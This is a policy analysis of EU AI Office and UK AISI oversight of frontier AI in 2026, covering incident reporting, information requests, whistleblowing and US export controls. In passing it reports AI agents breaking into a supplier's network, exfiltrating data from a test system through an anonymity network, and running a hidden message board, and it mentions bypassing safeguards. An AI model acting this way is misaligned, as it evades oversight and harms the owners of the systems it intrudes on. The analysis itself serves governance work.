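OpenAI's narrow reading is defensible, because the code's deadlines apply to harm that has already happened, such as a death or a serious breach. A failed attempt may not count. By that standard, Anthropic probably didn't have to report what Mythos 5 did in AISI's test, even though AISI treated it as a serious incident. This is a poor rule for a regulator that wants to prevent accidents, since a failed attack can reveal the same flaw in a model as a successful one.

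Küsters wants the Commission to clarify the duty through the code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate reporting mechanism. He points out that independent aviation accident investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones. Guidance could settle how serious an incident must be, but it couldn't override an exclusion written into the Act. The EU would probably have to amend the Act to make developers report incidents with unreleased models. Until then, the Commission has to rely on developers to volunteer the information.

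### The first requests for information

On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, its officials told reporters that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The official who described the companies' private notices didn't rule out more formal steps.

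Sources give different dates for the first requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to Monday 24 August. This fits an interview published on Wednesday 26 August, in which Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, as reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The 29 August date in some accounts is therefore too late. On 1 September the Commission publicly confirmed that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

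The requests had two tracks:

| | Safety track | Copyright track |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Some developers of the most advanced models | More than 30 companies |
| Subject | Protection of models against theft, access for outside evaluators, use of outside safety advice, monitoring after release | Compliance with EU copyright rules |
| Why these companies | The Commission wasn't already in close dialogue with them | They hadn't published the required summary of training data or hadn't answered informal questions |

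The two tracks may have overlapped. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which suggests that all recipients got the same basic request and providers of the most capable models got an extra part. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, but the Commission didn't name them.

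The AI Office titled the first batch of requests "Simple request for information". The Commission hasn't published the deadlines for replying. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and Euractiv reported that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. A company could therefore gain some time by ignoring the first request, though it would also draw attention to itself.

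Copyright enforcement is a fairly good test of what legal power adds, because the Commission had already asked some of these companies informally and got no answer. If they now publish their training-data summaries, the formal request is the obvious explanation. Anyone can check whether they do, because the summaries must be public.

The safety questions are harder to assess from outside. They cover the right subjects, since the summer's incidents were largely failures of monitoring. Virkkunen asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The answers may contain security secrets, so the Commission is unlikely to publish them.

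### From dialogue to formal requests for OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office seems not to have sent safety questions to OpenAI and Anthropic at first. Virkkunen said in August that not every provider had received such questions, because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them. In mid-September the Commission said it was in close contact with both companies but didn't say whether either had received a formal request.

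The Commission's public statements became more threatening. On 11 September, Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission hadn't previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents.

By mid-October the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the office had found the documents the companies provided voluntarily insufficient. At a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen confirmed only that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The link between the requests and the two companies' incidents comes from Euronews.

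If the report is accurate, this is the best example so far of the EU's legal powers going further than voluntary cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic had decided which documents to hand over, and the AI Office could require more, whereas AISI could only have asked again.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as "investigating" the two companies. That word is a little strong, because requests for information come before any formal investigation. The Commission hasn't published the companies' replies or announced any follow-up, such as a model evaluation, an order to reduce a risk or binding commitments.

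On 16 September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster and disclosed further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions. The Commission's warnings probably helped, since it had asked for faster reporting, among other things. Earlier that month Regnier had warned that incident reports were "not just a tick-box", and five days before the announcement he had mentioned recalls. But OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to act. The RubyGems researchers had just embarrassed it, current and former employees of AI companies were voicing concerns in public, and the heads of the leading developers had agreed that weekend to do more on safety.

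### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office also opened three channels through which other people can tell it about a developer:

- **A public complaint tool.** Any person or organisation can report a suspected breach that falls under the AI Office's exclusive authority.
- **A channel for downstream providers.** These are companies that build products on someone else's model. European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that they can complain if they think the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55.
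- **A whistleblower tool.** People who work with an AI provider can report possible breaches confidentially.

Downstream providers are well placed to notice missing documentation because they need it for their own products. They are less likely to know about a test that went wrong at a developer, and they may hesitate to complain about a supplier they depend on.

The whistleblower tool could be most useful for incidents like those of the summer. An engineer at Larch who saw an unreleased model break into a supplier's network could tell the AI Office in March, even if Larch had no duty to report it. The AI Office could then ask about the incident, or at least know what to look for in the model report in May. This would work only if engineers trusted the tool to protect their identity, which is difficult when only a few people know about an incident.

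Independent researchers showed how useful such information can be when they exposed the RubyGems case on a website about four months after it happened. There is no public sign yet that any of the three channels has led to a request for information.

### What four months without a fine shows

The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest precedent. The DSA's duties for very large platforms began in August 2023. According to Christoph, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year.

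The absence of AI Act fines by December 2026 is almost no evidence that the AI Office is lenient, because even a strict regulator would be unlikely to gather evidence and hear the developer's defence within four months.

The absence of formal proceedings is slightly more informative. Suppose a determined regulator had a 50% chance of opening a case within four months and a timid one had a 10% chance. Someone who began by thinking both types equally likely, and then saw no case, should now put the chance of a timid regulator at

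0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64%

These percentages are invented, but they show that the evidence should move an observer only a little.

The comparison with the DSA isn't exact. Christoph notes that the DSA team was larger and had experience from years of competition cases, so the AI Office might reasonably be slower. But the AI Office had already spent a year in informal contact with developers, and the summer's incidents were obvious places to start. Some of those incidents would be difficult first cases. The Hugging Face break-in happened before the fining powers began, and OpenAI could argue in court that the Act didn't cover its tests. The Commission may prefer to begin with a company that hasn't published its training-data summary.

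Christoph argues that the early DSA cases changed platforms' behaviour without any fines, because companies saw that the Commission was willing to act. He gives no figures, but the claim is plausible. Before August he had also suggested that the AI Office could send routine requests to all signatories instead of waiting for something to go wrong. The Office did a bit of both. Its copyright questions were routine follow-up with companies that hadn't complied or answered, while its safety questions came just after a series of incidents.

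Summer 2027 will be a better test of the AI Office. If by then it has received weak answers from OpenAI or Anthropic and still hasn't evaluated a model, secured a commitment or opened a case, the comparison with the DSA will no longer justify its lack of further action.

### Britain's response

AISI first had to deal with an incident of its own. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Within about an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI also stopped related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. It published its findings about a week later, after notifying GitHub, where most of the activity had taken place. It also planned an independent review by METR.

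AISI acknowledged its mistakes in the report. Staff had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Errors in some of the instructions made the task appear unsolvable by the intended route. AISI had no dedicated live monitoring for the tests, so it caught the problem through general network security three days after it began. It promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved as intended, and began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

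AISI compares well with OpenAI, which took about two months to notice its agents' message board, but AISI had only 122 runs to monitor and OpenAI had far more. AISI also had less to lose commercially from publishing. Even so, its report gave the public detailed evidence about how two developers' models behave, which the AI Office's confidential requests have not yet done.

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the minister, Narayan, to ask what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face and whether he thought they were adequate. In the letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough.

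Three days later, Narayan (2026) made a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*. He said all the incidents had arisen in testing or development, some in badly configured environments or with tasks that couldn't be completed as instructed. He thought existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. But he warned of a significant risk to public safety and national security if AI capabilities advance faster than the methods for controlling them.

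In the statement, Narayan didn't answer Onwurah's question about reporting requirements or announce any new duties for developers. Narayan instead promised to consider whether existing cybersecurity frameworks and guidance should be clarified or strengthened for autonomous AI, with AISI supplying evidence. If ordinary precautions would have prevented the incidents, requiring developers to take them should add little burden.

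Narayan did say that the government had committed £115 million in new money to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a national capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents. That is more than AISI's annual budget of £66 million, but he didn't say how the money would be divided or how long it would have to last.

In October the Cabinet Office announced that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to such incidents. It expected a major incident to spread faster and further than the emergencies governments normally plan for. Ministers are considering near-miss reporting, which could cover cases outside the EU's rules. Until they introduce a reporting duty, the response team may first hear of an incident from the victim, as happened when Hugging Face disclosed an attack without knowing whose models were behind it.

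## How the two bodies depend on each other and on the United States

AISI has testers and the AI Office has legal powers, so each could supply what the other lacks. They can share staff and methods fairly easily, but evidence is harder to share because developers give AISI much of its information in confidence. Both also depend on the US government, which in June 2026 cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models and in September asked developers to withhold new models from AISI.

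### Staff, software and joint tests

At least three people have moved between the two bodies. Friederike Grosse-Holz went from AISI to the AI Office's safety unit, and Transformer reported that at least two people went the other way in 2025. The exchange is uneven because the AI Office's citizenship rule normally bars AISI's British and American testers from joining.

Software is easier to share. AISI's testing platform, Inspect, is public, so the AI Office or its contractors can run dozens of AISI's evaluations without asking permission. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AI safety non-profits around the world already use AISI's tools. But developers can train their models to pass a public test, and AISI can't publish tests that draw on secret knowledge about weapons.

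Both bodies also belong to an international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In July 2025 the network published its third joint testing exercise, on AI agents. AISI led the cybersecurity part, and the Commission also participated. The participants compared test methods rather than judging models, so the exercise gave the Commission practice but no evidence about any developer.

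Britain signed a formal agreement on AI safety with the United States in April 2024, and AISI has one with Singapore's institute. A similar memorandum between AISI and the AI Office was still a proposal in March 2025.

### A plan for dividing the work

That proposal came from Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative hosts on its website. Its eight authors, from universities and think tanks, sorted the two bodies' shared work into four levels of engagement:

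| Level | What it means | Where they recommended it |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Staff from both bodies solve a problem together | Technical standards, international summits, joint tests, staff exchanges |
| Coordination | Each body adapts its work to fit the other's | Deciding who evaluates which models, measuring results the same way |
| Communication | Each tells the other what it knows, without expecting it to change course | Risk monitoring, incident reports |
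| Separation | Each works alone | Tests that involve secrets, matters on which the two governments' priorities differ |

Thurnherr and colleagues' most practical idea was dividing the work. AISI would invent new tests and study the most advanced AI abilities, while the AI Office would standardise evaluations and build them into its regulatory work. The two bodies could also recognise each other's results. The researchers thought AISI's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would be particularly useful to the AI Office.

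The exchange would have been one-sided at the time, because AISI had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none. Joint testing had to wait until the office had a technical unit, which it now has. The two bodies have also come to divide the work roughly as proposed, with AISI building harder cyber ranges and the AI Office overseeing the code of practice, but this is probably more because they have different jobs than because of the brief.

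The two bodies still duplicate some work. AISI already researches all four risks that the code requires developers to assess, and the Commission's tender for outside experts covers the same four. Some of this overlap is useful, because if two teams test a model separately and get different answers, at least one of them has made a mistake that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

The incidents of summer 2026 were an obvious occasion to exchange incident reports, as Thurnherr and colleagues had recommended. It isn't publicly known whether AISI told the Commission about its own incident before publishing, or whether the Commission shared with Britain what OpenAI and Anthropic had told it. Britain would also have less to offer in a regular exchange, because no British law requires developers to report incidents to AISI.

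### AISI's findings as evidence for the EU

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons, and the panel may use information it has gathered itself. Its members are also free to cite reports that AISI has published.

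Such a report may not be enough to show a concrete risk, as the hacking results of December 2026 illustrate. AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a hardened network, which is a good reason to worry about the model. But AISI had switched the cyber safeguards off, and a setup error had given the model a foothold. OpenAI could answer that the product it sells in Europe has safeguards. The panel would also need evidence that people can get past those safeguards.

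AISI often has that kind of evidence, since finding ways past safeguards is a large part of its work. It gives the details to the developer and has good reason not to publish a working attack, so the panel is least likely to see the findings that would help an EU case most.

In theory, AISI could privately pass what it learns from developers to the EU AI Office. Thurnherr and colleagues list proprietary information and national security among the reasons for keeping some work separate, because each extra recipient increases the risk of a leak. Developers would also be less open with AISI if it shared their information with a regulator that could fine them.

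Confidential information doesn't flow easily from Brussels to London either. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange it with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. AISI has always insisted that it isn't a regulator, so it may not qualify. If the AI Office wanted to show AISI's testers a developer's model report and ask what is missing, it would have trouble doing so legally.

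It would be better for the AI Office to get AISI's findings from the developer. The code requires signatories to include available reports from outside evaluators in their model reports. If AISI gave Larch, the hypothetical developer, a written report before launch, Larch would probably have to pass it on to the AI Office, except for anything that national security law protects. If a developer hasn't signed the code, the Commission could ask for outside test results through a request for information. AISI wouldn't have to break a confidence in either case. Developers might then ask AISI to deliver bad news orally, but it's hard to fix a complicated weakness without writing anything down.

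The Commission could also appoint AISI's staff as experts for an evaluation, but it would have to consider AISI's links to developers, including the money that OpenAI and Anthropic have given to its Alignment Project. AISI might well refuse, since it could lose the developers' trust by doing the work.

### The export order of June 2026

Both bodies also need the US government to let them see American models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the requirement and calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short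 notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic considered the method narrow and the flaws it had exposed minor. It said that AISI, the US government and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. US officials may have considered AISI's work, but it didn't change their decision.

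On 26 June they let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and on 30 June they lifted the order. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic still had to negotiate with the government over wider access to Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that Anthropic had offered the EU access in early June after weeks of talks, and that the EU lost it within days.

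The order lasted only 18 days, but neither European body could have done anything about it. AISI's arrangement with Anthropic is voluntary and couldn't override a licence requirement. The Commission's powers hadn't taken effect yet, and might not have helped even if they had. If Washington put Larch under the same order today and the Commission demanded access for an evaluation, Larch could obey only one of them. Refusing the Commission would risk a fine, while breaking American export law could put Larch's executives in prison. The Commission couldn't usefully threaten to withdraw the model from the EU market either, because Washington would already have removed it.

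The Commerce Department had used a letter to make a frontier developer withdraw a model from its customers. Neither AISI nor the Commission has forced a developer to do that. Anthropic replied that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The AI Act comes much closer to that description than the letter did, but it is also much slower.

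A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. This is sensible, since the June order overrode the companies' own arrangements. But the American administration reversed its policy in 18 days, so it could also go back on a guarantee.

### Washington tests first

The June order was part of a wider change in American policy. In May, while opposing wider access to Mythos, the US government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order of 2 June asked developers to submit new models voluntarily for 30 days of testing before general release. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6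 to approved partners, its first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

Because of this, AISI now competes with CAISI, its American counterpart, for the same few weeks before a launch. The two still have good reasons to cooperate, since AISI has the larger capacity and CAISI has the backing of the government that controls access. They jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024 and attacked Anthropic's safeguards together in 2025.

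In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior official told Politico that the request was justified "because they're American companies" and was standing policy for every new frontier model. The official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to cover Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September.

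This was nominally a request to wait, but it could have much the same effect as a ban. Suppose Larch has a finished model 30 days before launch. If American testers use all 30 days and AISI has to wait for them, AISI can't start until launch day. It can still find weaknesses, but Larch's customers will already have the model.

Washington dropped the request in October, 17 days after Politico reported it. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing the Telegraph, attributes the decision to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The Cabinet Office confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". Before 2026, as far as was publicly known, AISI's access had depended only on the developers.

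### McBride's two-year warning

Keegan McBride, of the Tony Blair Institute, thinks any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years is "unserious". According to TNW, he argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so foreign institutes that need early access to American models can look as if they are trying to govern American technology from abroad. If US officials see AISI that way, its skill doesn't protect it, and better testing might even make it less welcome.

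Events in June and September support his view. Both times, Washington restricted foreign access to new models for reasons unrelated to AISI's conduct. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that the government must now approve the partners who get early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The White House calls the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree. Unrelated disputes could also hinder Britain's access. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get models earlier if it weren't "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its rules on online speech.

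There is also good evidence on the other side. Both restrictions ended within weeks, and AISI was testing new models from Anthropic and OpenAI again by November. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, so the policy the American official described either didn't apply to every model or left AISI enough time to test before release. The US also benefits from AISI's work, at least until CAISI can match it.

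McBride is probably right that Britain can't plan on uninterrupted access, but losing access completely within two years looks less likely than having to wait behind American testers. AISI would then have less time to test models before launch, and sometimes none.

AISI could prepare for this by doing more work that doesn't need early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it has a chance to prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier developers. It can test released models and Chinese open-weight ones, fund research and help British organisations respond to incidents. This work would be useful to the government, but it would give AISI fewer chances to find weaknesses in a model before its public release.

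Burnham's plan for common G20 standards could in theory make access less dependent on goodwill. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the US and China, so the plan depends on the US government, which interrupted AISI's access.

### The EU market as a source of pressure

The EU can threaten developers with the loss of a market that makes up about 17% of the world economy, which AISI can't do. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) expect this to matter more as training costs rise, because American developers will need foreign sales to recover their investment. They cite estimates that a single training run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. They also describe the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules everywhere because maintaining separate versions of a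 product is expensive.

This gives the AI Office more leverage than AISI has over models that developers sell to the public. Larch can refuse AISI and lose nothing, but it would lose a fifth of its sales if it left the EU. The AI Office has much less leverage over a model like Mythos, which Anthropic supplies only to vetted users. A developer loses little by keeping a model out of Europe if it doesn't plan to sell it widely there, and regulators may most want to examine models of this kind.

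The EU's market also gives it leverage over developers, but not over the US government. The US has repeatedly threatened to respond to European digital rules with trade measures. In September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs. That December, the US Trade Representative named European companies, including the French developer Mistral AI, that might face fees or restrictions in the US if the EU kept applying its digital rules in the same way.

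The possible cost is out of all proportion to an AI Act fine. Negele and colleagues put total trade between the US and the EU at $976 billion in 2024. If half of that was European exports, an extra tariff of one percentage point would come to

0.01 × $488 billion ≈ $4.9 billion a year

if the volume of trade stayed the same. That is more than 30 times Larch's maximum fine of €120 million. The Commission would have to weigh the case against Larch against the interests of carmakers and farmers who have nothing to do with AI.

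Trade pressure has not stopped the Commission from acting so far. In 2026 it sent American developers formal requests for information and publicly mentioned recalling their models. But answering a request takes a company some staff time, while a fine or a recall would give Washington a much stronger reason to retaliate. The first large penalty against an American developer will be a better test of how much trade pressure restrains the Commission.

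Europe could also threaten the supply of the most advanced chips, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Negele and colleagues advise caution, because ASML relies on American technology and Europe relies on the US for security, cloud computing and energy, so each side could do the other serious harm.

McBride's two-year limit is too short for the EU's leverage over products that developers sell to the public. Developers are unlikely to give up so large a market that soon, and the Commission can keep asking questions about a model for as long as it is on sale there. For restricted models, the EU is in nearly the same position as Britain, because it gets access when the developer offers it and the US government doesn't object.
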